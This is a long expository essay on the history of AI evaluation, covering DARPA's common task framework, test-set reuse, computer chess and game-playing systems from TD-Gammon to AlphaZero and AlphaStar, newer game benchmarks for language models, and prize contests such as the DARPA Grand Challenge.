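The greatest convenience for researchers was probably that they could test their own systems. The official evaluations took place about twice a year, but the scoring software was public and every team had the development data. Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon running one every hour. They could change one part of a system, run the scorer, and keep the change if the number improved. Researchers call this *hill climbing*, after a walker in fog who finds the summit by always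 stepping upwards. It suited a field in which most progress came from many small gains. Liberman says a 1% improvement was a reason to open the champagne. Hill climbing depends on automatic scoring, because no team could test a hundred small changes in a week if judges had to read every transcript.

Outsiders could also join, and in document search the organisers needed their systems to help select which documents to judge. In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a search test with half a million documents, at a time when research collections usually had fewer than 10,000. No staff could read that many documents to judge their relevance to each query. At 30 seconds a page, judging a more recent collection of 733 million web pages for one query would take almost 700 years. *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks* (Soboroff, Awad and colleagues, 2020) describes NIST's solution, *pooling*. Assessors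 read only the documents that the competing systems rank near the top, and the scorer treats all the others as irrelevant.

Pooling works only if the competing systems are varied enough to find nearly all the relevant documents between them. NIST therefore proposed inviting teams from around the world instead of holding one of DARPA's usual closed evaluations. DARPA agreed, and the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) took place in 1992. Liberman said that one of the early conferences had 40 participants, of which DARPA funded only four. Harman's *The Text REtrieval Conferences (TRECs)* lists 25 participating systems in 1992 and 36 in 1995, so 40 may be a round number. Either way, most teams took part without DARPA funding. By 2004, TREC had 103 participating groups from 21 countries.

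These teams came partly because TREC gave them a far larger test collection, with relevance judgements that someone else had paid for. Before TREC, nobody had been paying for test collections, so universities labelled their own documents by hand and guarded the results jealously. Shared tasks also demanded less background knowledge. *Datasets* mentions researchers who set records in Chinese-to-English translation and cite the fact that none of them speaks Chinese as evidence that they could not have tailored the method to the language. In a talk summary published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), Liberman said that the method's most important effects might be lower barriers to entry and faster communication among scientists.

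The last attraction was that results accumulated. For several years Yann LeCun, who helped create the MNIST set of handwritten digits, kept a list on his website of the error rates different methods had achieved on MNIST. In February 1999 the list had 28 entries, from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. A newcomer could learn in a minute which approaches were promising and what figure to beat. Bledsoe's contemporaries had taken several years to compare four or five methods by post.

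In 2018 Liberman described the method as "the standard research paradigm" in experimental computational science. DARPA's money helped start its spread, but he notes that many groups joined without DARPA funding. MNIST's users had no common sponsor either, so money can't fully explain why the method spread.

The version that spread most widely was looser than DARPA's. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a modern predictive benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. This version has no neutral evaluator or compulsory meetings, and it often drops the secrecy of the test data too. For example, anyone can download MNIST's test images and labels. Church (2017) suggests in *Emerging trends* that Wayne succeeded so well that the enterprise no longer needs him.

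### Did the framework matter more than the algorithms?

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, called the common task framework, combined with a culture that cares about prediction above all, machine learning's "secret sauce". He thinks outsiders wrongly credit the field's progress to other things. He later widened the argument to cover shared data, shared code and open challenges. Where all three are present, a researcher can rerun a rival's work within hours, improve on it and publish the new score, and then the rival can do the same. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar case in a reply to Donoho. In their view, this cycle of copying and improvement moves the field forward, while particular algorithms come and go.

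Several famous breakthroughs fit the argument because their winning algorithms were already old. Hidden Markov models had existed for about twenty years before BBN's victory. The neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest was, according to Koch and Peterson, nearly identical in design to one LeCun had built in 1989. The technique that became famous through the Netflix Prize for film recommendations had appeared in a 1998 paper on the same problem. In each case, a public score led people to adopt a method they could have used earlier.

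The same cases suggest a rival explanation, that progress depended on faster computers and more data. Makhoul says that earlier computers were too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train hidden Markov models properly. A scoreboard in 1975 might well have misled researchers by ranking those models last. The 2012 network had about 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 10,000 in its predecessor, and its builders could train it only because they had graphics processors and more than a million labelled photographs. *Datasets* notes that in the 1990s a simpler technique, the support vector machine, did about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits, and that this was one reason why interest in neural networks dwindled. The advantage of neural networks became clear only on larger datasets.

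Donoho and Recht's claim is well supported if they mean that the framework did more than any single algorithm. It is much harder to show that it did more than computing power and data. Shared tests ensured that researchers noticed when a method started to work and quickly dropped the methods it beat.

### Why reused test sets misled less than expected

Statisticians had good reason to expect the looser version to fail. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and ran tens of thousands of evaluations on the popular ones. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

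The danger comes from feedback. Suppose that researchers test *k* models on *n* test items. If they choose all the models before seeing any scores, the largest gap between a model's test score and its true performance will be at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If they may choose each model in the light of earlier scores, the gap can grow to the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

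With 10,000 test items and 1,000 models, and ignoring constant factors, the first expression comes to about 2.6 percentage points and the second to about 32. An error of 32 points would make a leaderboard worthless.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, which Hardt wrote with Recht, describes how to produce the larger error. A researcher generates many programs that answer a test's yes-or-no questions at random, keeps those that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combination will score well above 50% on that test but will still get only half the answers right on new questions.

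To find out whether something like this had happened in practice, Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested many published models on the new images. Every model did worse. The drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field, which could mean that researchers had been fitting their models to the old test.

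The pattern of the drop points to a different cause. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, along an almost straight line, and on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least. If reuse of the old test had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to benefit from earlier scores on it. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new images differed slightly from the old ones, despite their care. MNIST allowed a similar check, because its original test set included 50,000 digits that later researchers had almost never used. Hardt also describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. When its creators trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

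Hardt and Recht offer two explanations for the small effect of reuse, though they don't think these explain everything. First, real models tend to get the same easy items right and the same hard items wrong, so a thousand of them cover far fewer possibilities than a thousand random guessers would. Second, researchers mostly care about, and publish, results that clearly beat the record. Hardt and Avrim Blum turned this habit into a procedure called the Ladder, which announces a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old record. Entrants learn little from a failed attempt, and Blum and Hardt proved that the announced record stays close to the leading model's true performance even after a great many submissions.

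If systems keep their rankings on new data but not their scores, a leaderboard is better evidence that one system beats another than that a system beats people. Claims of superhuman performance on a benchmark usually compare a machine's error rate with a human error rate on the same items. On slightly different items, the machine's error rate may change by as much as several years of progress had reduced it, and the human error rate need not change by the same amount. Games avoid this problem because the human and the machine can play each other.

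The reassuring evidence comes mostly from image classification, and in his essay Hardt warns against extending it to language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so nobody else knows how much material like the test a model has trained on. He suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the top ones. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which summarises work by Hardt's group, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds even when testers keep making the test harder by adding items chosen to defeat the current models.

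### What people disliked about it

Pierce's followers were unimpressed by the early programmes. Liberman paraphrases their objection as "You can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure." They were right that measurement cannot make an impossible goal possible, but the comparison was a poor prediction about speech recognition, where measured performance went on to improve steadily.

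Researchers objected to losing the freedom to set their own agenda, now that DARPA chose the problems and divided them into tasks. A colleague of Liberman's complained that he felt he was back in first grade, being told exactly what to do and then tested "over and over".

Others thought the method produced dull science. By 1995 this complaint had become common in machine learning, where David Aha's online collection of datasets had made comparisons easy. At that year's main conference, Lorenza Saitta attacked the collection because it let researchers publish small variations on existing algorithms with small improvements in the scores. Aha, who helped organise the workshop where she spoke, recalled her objections years later without disputing them. Liberman had welcomed small, dependable gains in speech recognition, so both sides agreed that the method produced them but disagreed about whether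 such work deserved to be published. Many of the gains may not have been real. *Datasets* points out that researchers rarely run the statistical tests needed to show that one model beats another, and cites a 2021 study which argued that many claimed records in vision and language would not survive such tests.

### No scoring program, no task

The procedure also excluded many problems. NIST released the scoring software at the start of a project, so somebody had to write it before a task could begin. For speech this was easy once people had transcribed the recordings. Document search took more human work, but assessors could judge the documents once and a program could reuse their judgements. However, a later system might find relevant documents that nobody had judged.

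Soboroff and colleagues explain why this fails for translation, summaries and captions. A search system picks items from a fixed collection, but a translation program writes sentences that may never have existed before. People then have to judge every new output, which rules out testing every hour, unless somebody invents a formula that compares the output with existing human translations, as the widely used metric BLEU does. Soboroff and colleagues call automatic evaluation of generated text "extremely difficult" and report that caption metrics often disagree with human judges and with one another.

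Liberman ended his 2018 talk with a list of unsolved problems that included lifelike conversation, clinical diagnosis and intelligent tutoring. He said that for each problem, researchers should ask what series of tasks would lead to success, which metrics suit each task, and what data each step needs. An obvious metric for tutoring would be the rise in a pupil's exam marks. A program could calculate this instantly, but the metric would reward a tutor for drilling pupils on the exam whether or not they understood the subject.

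## Why did AI researchers choose games?

AI researchers who chose games avoided most of the work that went into a shared speech test. Nobody had to transcribe recordings or design a metric, because the rules of a game determine who has won. In *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro points out that a program can easily simulate the board, apply the rules and work out the result. A researcher can therefore run thousands of games without paying anyone to watch them. Clubs and federations had also already ranked the human experts in popular games.

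Checkers and Go have fixed rules and clear winners too, so these advantages don't explain why chess became the field's favourite.

### What Shannon and Simon wanted from chess

Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory, wrote the first article on how to program a computer to play chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, admitted that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance". He hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" for more significant problems, such as designing circuits, routing telephone calls, translating languages and making simple military decisions. He gave four reasons for starting with chess:

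- The allowed moves and the goal, checkmate, are sharply defined.
- The game is not trivial, but it is not too difficult either.
- People believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so a good chess machine would force them to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking.
- Chess has separate squares, pieces and turns, which suit a digital computer.

Only the first of these reasons is about a clear measure of success. Herbert Simon cared more about the link between chess and thinking. The historian Nathan Ensmenger reports in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

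In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell also required the computer to make good moves for the right reasons. They wanted to simulate human thought, so a strong program that worked in some other way would not have helped them. The rules of chess can't test for this, because a checkmate counts as a win however the player found it.

### How ratings put programs and people on one scale

A single win is weak evidence of strength, because weaker players sometimes beat stronger ones. Chess organisations dealt with this by rating their players. The US Chess Federation adopted the system of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physicist, in the 1960s. If player A has rating *Ra* and player B has rating *Rb*, A's expected score is

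$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose that A is rated 200 points above B. The exponent is then −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A should therefore score about 76 points in 100 games, for example with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

After each game, the system adds *K*(*S* − *E*) to the player's rating, where *S* is the actual score and *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With *K* at 20, A gains about 5 points for beating B and drops about 15 for losing. Ratings therefore settle near the level that best predicts a player's results.

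Chess programs could join the same rating system as human players. In 1967, MIT's MacHack Six became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play. From then on, "better than humans" could mean a rating higher than any person's, and anyone could see how far programs were from reaching it.

A few years before a computer beat the world champion, *Computer Chess*, an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, used this rating scale to forecast when programs would catch up with the best human player. The best programs had gained about 40 points a year over two decades, while the best human rating had gained about two. If both trends continued, the ratings would meet in 1997 at about 2,820.

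Experts who based their predictions on the methods were less accurate than the trend line. At a 1991 conference panel published as *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues), Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta said that conventional chess programs would be unable to beat the world champion in a match "for a long time to come". In 1996 the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, as he admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match in 1997. The trend line's success was partly luck. The article that presented it gave 1994 as a more likely date, because IBM was building a much faster machine.

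The article ended, however, by predicting that a computer champion would teach researchers little about other areas of AI. The next challenges, including language, robotics and common sense, lacked "this sort of crisp linear scale", so researchers would first have to work out how to measure progress.

### Why deep search took over

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time to play chess by correspondence. He said chess was the drosophila of AI. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap, quick to reproduce and simple enough to study. Kronrod's comparison implied that researchers could likewise learn about intelligence in general by studying chess.

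What they learned depended on how the programs worked. Shannon had described a method called *minimax*, in which the program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, down to a fixed depth. It scores each position at the bottom with a formula. Shannon's formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as the number of moves available. Finally, the program works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself.

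Shannon illustrated this with three possible moves for White and three replies to each. Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first move. A later refinement, *alpha-beta pruning*, skips lines of play that cannot change the decision. Once the program has calculated that the first move guarantees +1 and that one reply to the second move leads to −7, it can skip the other replies to the second move.

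Searching every line of play to the end of a chess game is impossible. Shannon estimated that there were about 10<sup>120</sup> variations from the opening position. He therefore preferred a program that would examine only promising moves, as people do, and expected one that examined every move to be slow and weak.

Minimax programs did better in tournaments than selective programs, which examined only the moves that looked promising and sometimes discarded the best one. Minimax was also easy to program, and Microchess, a minimax program from 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could change the scoring formula without breaking the rest of the program, and the same program could search further and play better on a faster computer. After Chess 4.0, which relied on minimax and alpha-beta pruning, won the main American computer chess championship in the early 1970s, programmers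 almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

Ensmenger argues that the success of computer chess distracted AI researchers from more general ideas. Chess programs improved every year while other branches of AI were falling short of what researchers had promised, and the improvement attracted attention and prestige. But psychologists were finding that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns. As the programs got better, their play resembled human play less. In Ensmenger's view, computer chess produced many programs and papers but few basic insights.

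He doesn't blame the rules of chess for this, or credit them with the game's popularity among researchers. Chess had a standard notation that made centuries of recorded games usable as data. It also had books of openings and endgame puzzles for testing programs, a tournament circuit, and players who were used to unseen opponents from correspondence chess. Many early programmers played chess, partly because computer companies looked for chess players when hiring. Go was little known outside Asia. Several games had equally clear winners, so habit and culture strongly influenced which ones researchers chose.

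### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who had worked on chess programs himself, disliked the effect tournaments had on them. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had "rarely pursued scientific objectives" and had become more like a sport and a business. He repeated the complaint in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory. There he compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. This would produce some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

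McCarthy named three abilities that he thought harder problems would require:

- People discard unpromising moves early. Chess programs had done this too, until about 1969.
- People reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times over.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each part before considering how they interact. Chess programs treated the board as a whole.

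To show why the last ability matters, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but existing programs would be unable to search deeply. He proposed severely limiting computing power in contests, perhaps to one second per move on identical personal computers, so that winning would require better ideas rather than a faster machine.

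He also recalled trying to persuade a DARPA manager in the 1970s that a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support" in the dissertation. Measurable results had persuaded the sponsors of speech research, but they evidently did not make chess respectable to every funder.

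### What chess gave to the rest of AI

David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International defended chess research at the 1991 panel. He listed ideas that had spread from chess to other areas of AI, including alpha-beta pruning and *iterative deepening*, in which a program searches one move deep, then two, then three, so that it always has an answer ready when time runs out. He said the field's output was more impressive because it had received little funding. He also valued chess for its "precise answers to performance questions", whereas in language research it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis was any improvement.

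Another speaker, Tony Marsland of the University of Alberta, thought researchers should learn from the tournaments themselves. Twenty years of championships had shown which methods worked, and he asked why researchers did not test language systems the same way. DARPA was already testing speech systems this way.

Schaeffer was more critical. He agreed that chess had shown how far simple search could go, but he wasn't sure the results justified the effort. Speed won games, so programmers preferred a short project that made part of a program 10% faster to a long one on programs that could learn. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who was working on IBM's chess machine, doubted human-like methods for a different reason. Strong players had repeatedly adjusted his machine's scoring formula, which usually helped little and sometimes did harm. He wanted to set the formula's weights statistically from records of good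 games.

Critics rightly complain that chess taught AI little about human thought, but chess did help psychologists study it. In experiments by Adriaan de Groot and others, strong players could rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, while weaker players made more mistakes. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, everyone did badly. This suggested that experts remember familiar patterns and do not simply have better memories.

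It is harder to show that AI would have learned more without the tournaments. The selective and human-like programs competed and lost. Go did not confirm all of McCarthy's predictions either. He wrote that dividing the position into parts was "absolutely necessary" for Go, but the program that beat a leading professional in 2016 had no separate procedure for doing so. It did reject weak moves early, a method chess programmers had given up, and combined this with the deep search that critics had called a dead end.

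### Backgammon and Deep Blue

Tesauro took Hsu's logic further with TD-Gammon, which he developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated each side's chances from a backgammon position, and the program chose the move with the best estimate. It learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result.

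Given only a description of the board, TD-Gammon reached a strong intermediate level. It came close to the best human players after Tesauro added features that backgammon experts consider important, as he reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*.

Dice add luck, which makes a short backgammon match a poor test of skill, so the useful measure was points won or lost per game. According to the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*, the first full version trained on 300,000 games and lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A 1993 version trained on 1.5 million games and lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. That made it roughly equal to an elite player, though 40 games are too few to settle which was better.

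Deep Blue learned far less and relied much more on search, using 480 specialised chess chips to evaluate as many as 200 million positions a second. It lost its first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996 by four points to two, but won the rematch in May 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) describes the rematch as the first match that a computer had won against a reigning world champion.

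Nobody disputed the rules or the score, but six games against one opponent were too few to give the machine an Elo rating. A one-point margin would be quite ordinary between evenly matched players. Ensmenger adds that IBM dismantled the machine straight after the match and never explained how it worked in enough detail to satisfy researchers. DARPA's rules for speech recognition would have required the winning team to explain its methods to its rivals.

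The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter narrowed his idea of thinking, much as Shannon had foreseen. He said he used to believe that chess required thought, but now realised that a player could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

### One agent for 49 Atari games

A program built for one game might succeed because its designers knew that game well. Testing a program on many games makes this less likely. In 2012 researchers at the University of Alberta released the Arcade Learning Environment, which let learning programs play old games for the Atari 2600 console. The games differ widely, but each displays a score.

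DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, published its first results on Atari games in December 2013. Its agent, later known as DQN, received the screen images and the score as input and could press the console's buttons. It learned to predict how many points pressing each button would eventually lead to. It beat earlier methods on six of the seven games tested and a human expert on three.

The full test appeared in *Nature* in 2015 and covered 49 games. DeepMind trained a separate copy of the network on each game but kept the design and settings the same throughout. To compare games with very different scoring, the researchers used

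$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}$$

On a scale where pressing buttons at random earns 0 and the human tester earns 100, the agent exceeded 75 on 29 of the 49 games. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball along the top. It made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring anything.

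The human score came from a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game, while the agent had the equivalent of about 38 days. A score above 100 therefore meant "better than this tester", and record holders on many of the games score far higher than the tester did. The game score was exact, but "human level" depended on which human DeepMind chose.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

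Go was the obvious exception to AI's success at board games. A player has around 40 possible moves in a chess position and up to 361 in a Go position, and nobody had found a simple formula like Shannon's for judging who was ahead in Go. When Ensmenger wrote in 2011, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs.

DeepMind's AlphaGo chose moves through a search guided by two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and another that estimated the chance of winning from a position. The first network learned to imitate the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Lee's single win showed that the program could still misjudge a position badly.

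AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, used no human games. It began with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and learned each game by playing against itself. In the first published chess match, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Critics objected that an unusual time limit and little memory had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind then ran 1,000 games under conditions closer to a tournament. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

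That is a score of 57.45%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of only about 52 points. The programs differed more strikingly in how they searched. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero was closer to the selective player Shannon had wanted, although thousands of specialised chips were needed to train it.

In these matches AlphaZero played other programs, not people. By 2017 the best chess programs were so much stronger than people that beating one of them showed AlphaZero was superhuman at chess. Ensmenger had written that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, had no second period of importance in research. AlphaZero arguably gave it one. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov thought that the same approach might work in any field where a program can generate its own knowledge, though he noted that chess is a "closed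 system".

### StarCraft and Dota, with conditions attached

In board games, both players see everything and take turns. In the strategy video games *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*, players act at the same time, see only part of the map, and make thousands of decisions in a match. Each match still had a clear winner, but the organisers had to decide what would make a match between people and computers fair, because a computer can click faster and more accurately than any person.

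In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional *StarCraft II* players 5–0 each. All the games used one map and one of the three races, which one of the professionals did not usually play. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. A new version that had to use the camera lost a live game to the other professional.

The company tightened the conditions for its 2019 test. AlphaStar played all three races anonymously on the public server, used a camera view, and could take no more than 22 actions in any five-second period. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, which was exceptional but not superhuman in the sense of beating the best players.

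OpenAI's system for *Dota 2*, a game between teams of five, lost twice to professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI had restricted both sides to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and removed some items and abilities. The system also received information directly from the game software rather than from the screen. It had trained for ten months and, by OpenAI's estimate, played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and the system won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

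Under these restrictions, OpenAI's program beat the champions at a smaller version of their game. The results were just as exact, but nobody found out how the program would have done at the full game.

### Why DeepMind started with games

DeepMind's founders wanted to build a general-purpose AI. Demis Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), calls games "the perfect proving ground" for the company's early work. One of his three criteria for a suitable problem is a clear quantity to optimise. He told Scientific American, in *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, that games were a more efficient place to develop and test AI but were "never the end goal".

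Hassabis gave both explanations after the strategy had worked, so they may sound tidier than the original decision was. But the Atari work supports him, since a company that only wanted a strong *Breakout* player would not have used the same design for 48 other games.

Demis Hassabis's background may also help explain the choice of games. He reached master standard at chess at 13, helped design the video game *Theme Park* as a teenager, and later founded a games studio. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, co-founded that studio and wrote his doctoral thesis on computer Go. Both men knew the games, the people who played them and the software. Founders trained in medicine might have seen equally measurable problems in hospital records.

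Publicity mattered too, and a match between a person and a machine is easy to follow. Before Deep Blue's victory, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, promoted the event as "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov" (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Be Afraid*, 1997). McCarthy suspected that large companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. DeepMind was a young company that needed investors and recruits, and Google bought it in January 2014, about a month after the first Atari paper appeared. A clear score helps publicity because journalists can report who won without judging the research, but it isn't enough, since a record at Othello would have been just as measurable and far fewer people would have watched.

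### Games as tests for language models

Interest moved away from games as language models improved. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, write that researchers no longer see games as the route to general AI. They argue that a program that masters chess has adapted to chess without becoming adaptable. They propose games whose rules change without warning. For example, a rook might start moving like a bishop, or a program trained on chess variants might have to play poker after seeing a handful of example games. Wilkins had suggested a similar test in 1991, a tournament in which programs would learn the rules only when the match began.

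Games returned in 2025 as tests of general-purpose models. Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena in August with a chess tournament for eight language models. The models could not consult a chess program, and a model that kept proposing illegal moves forfeited the game. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Specialised chess programs would have easily beaten both, but the organisers wanted to test how well models that were not built for chess could plan. Opponents also get harder to beat as models improve, whereas a fixed list of questions becomes too easy or leaks into the training data.

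In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out who is lying. Werewolf gives an exact result for a kind of persuasion, which is otherwise hard to score, but only among players who all expect to be deceived.

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation previewed in 2025 and released in full in March 2026, comes closest to what Wilkins had in mind. It consists of small, unfamiliar video games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by experimenting, and the score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number that people need. A system can still benefit from extra computing power between moves, but it can't use that power to play the millions of practice games that TD-Gammon and AlphaZero relied on.

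## What did prizes and public competitions select for?

A game comes with rules for deciding who has won, but anyone who offers a prize for something else has to write their own rules. The losers have to accept the result, even though they may have spent years and their own money on the contest. They can accuse a panel of judges of favouritism or poor taste, but a time measured with a stopwatch is much harder to dispute.

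People also need to estimate their chances before they enter. DARPA wrote the first description of its robot race to help potential contestants decide whether to take part and what kind of vehicle to build. Netflix (2006) gave the condition for its annual progress prizes as "No improvement, no prize," so anyone could measure a program's error at home and work out how far it was from winning a prize.

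### What researchers wanted from a challenge

Some researchers wanted problems with clear end points even without prize money. At AAAI's 1996 conference, Bart Selman of AT&T asked five colleagues to propose problems for the field. Their proposals appear in Selman, Brooks and colleagues (1996), *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*. Selman wanted ambitious but concrete problems that researchers had a good chance of solving within five to ten years. His model was Deep Blue, which had recently lost its first match against Kasparov but had played remarkably well. He also hoped well-defined problems would help measure progress, because it was hard to tell whether a piece of work brought AI closer to its ultimate goals.

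Most of the proposals were vaguer than he had asked for. Nils Nilsson of Stanford came fairly close by proposing a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon wanted programs that would read the web and turn it into a knowledge base. Rodney Brooks of MIT deliberately chose general challenges, such as a program that plays chess the way a person does. A prize for most of these would have been difficult to award without dispute.

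Brooks also thought that moderately good results from some approaches had led to "winner-take-all trends" that ended other promising work. He wrote that a new approach might perform worse than the old one for many years before overtaking it, or might turn out to be wrong. Someone with an approach like that has little reason to enter a contest with a deadline.

The UK Computing Research Committee later drew up 13 criteria for a grand challenge in computing, listed in BCS's *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*. Two of them concern scoring. It should be obvious how far and when researchers have met the challenge, and there should be clear criteria for who is winning. The others include scientific curiosity, public appeal and useful intermediate results, and the committee did not expect any challenge to meet all 13. Scientists could therefore adopt a challenge with no clear finish, but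 an organiser awarding prize money needed one.

The committee's examples also suggest that a good prize problem has to be achievable as well as have a clear finish. It listed a championship chess program as "completed" but a professional-standard Go program as "too difficult", although the rules of Go determine the winner just as exactly.

### A race across the desert

In 2003 DARPA, which had spent years scoring speech recognisers, announced a race for driverless vehicles. Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. According to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), DARPA took its inspiration from Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic and from Deep Blue. The prize would go to the team whose vehicle finished a desert course fastest, in under ten hours and without human help.

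Fifteen vehicles set out across the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004, competing for a $1 million prize from DARPA. The route was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, covered 7.4 miles. Nobody won, and DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race, over 132 miles, on 8 October 2005. For that race, 195 teams applied, 23 raced and five finished. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the runner-up. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that all but one of the 23 had gone further than the best vehicle in 2004.

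The race mostly tested whether vehicles could find the road and avoid stationary objects at speed. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) explain in *Stanley* that two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 points along the route, with the width of the course and the speed limit for each stretch, so the vehicles didn't need to plan a route. They didn't have to deal with traffic either, because when a fast vehicle caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could drive round it like any fixed obstacle. DARPA had also told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course, so Stanford treated the race as a software problem.

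The finishing times ranked the vehicles exactly but were weak evidence of which was best. The average speeds imply that the first three finished within about 20 minutes of each other, on a course that would have taken about six hours at the speed limits. A second run might easily have changed the order. Carnegie Mellon's vehicles, which came second and third, received no prize.

DARPA timed the 2005 race, but its staff still had to judge which teams could enter. They assessed 136 videos and visited 118 teams to help choose the 43 that went on to a qualifying event. They then let only 23 vehicles race, partly because the permit for the land allowed no more than 25. An undisputed result was also expensive to produce, as DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the contest in addition to the $2 million prize.

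DARPA told Congress that the race had shown "conclusively" that driverless vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds, but that nobody had yet built one that could operate safely in all environments, including close to people. Its next contest, the 2007 Urban Challenge, added moving traffic in a staged city. DARPA (2014) reports that six of the 11 finalists completed the course, and that the winner scored the most points for time and for following California's driving rules. An unsafe or illegal manoeuvre could eliminate a vehicle. The task was closer to real driving, but officials now had to judge how well a vehicle drove as well as how fast.

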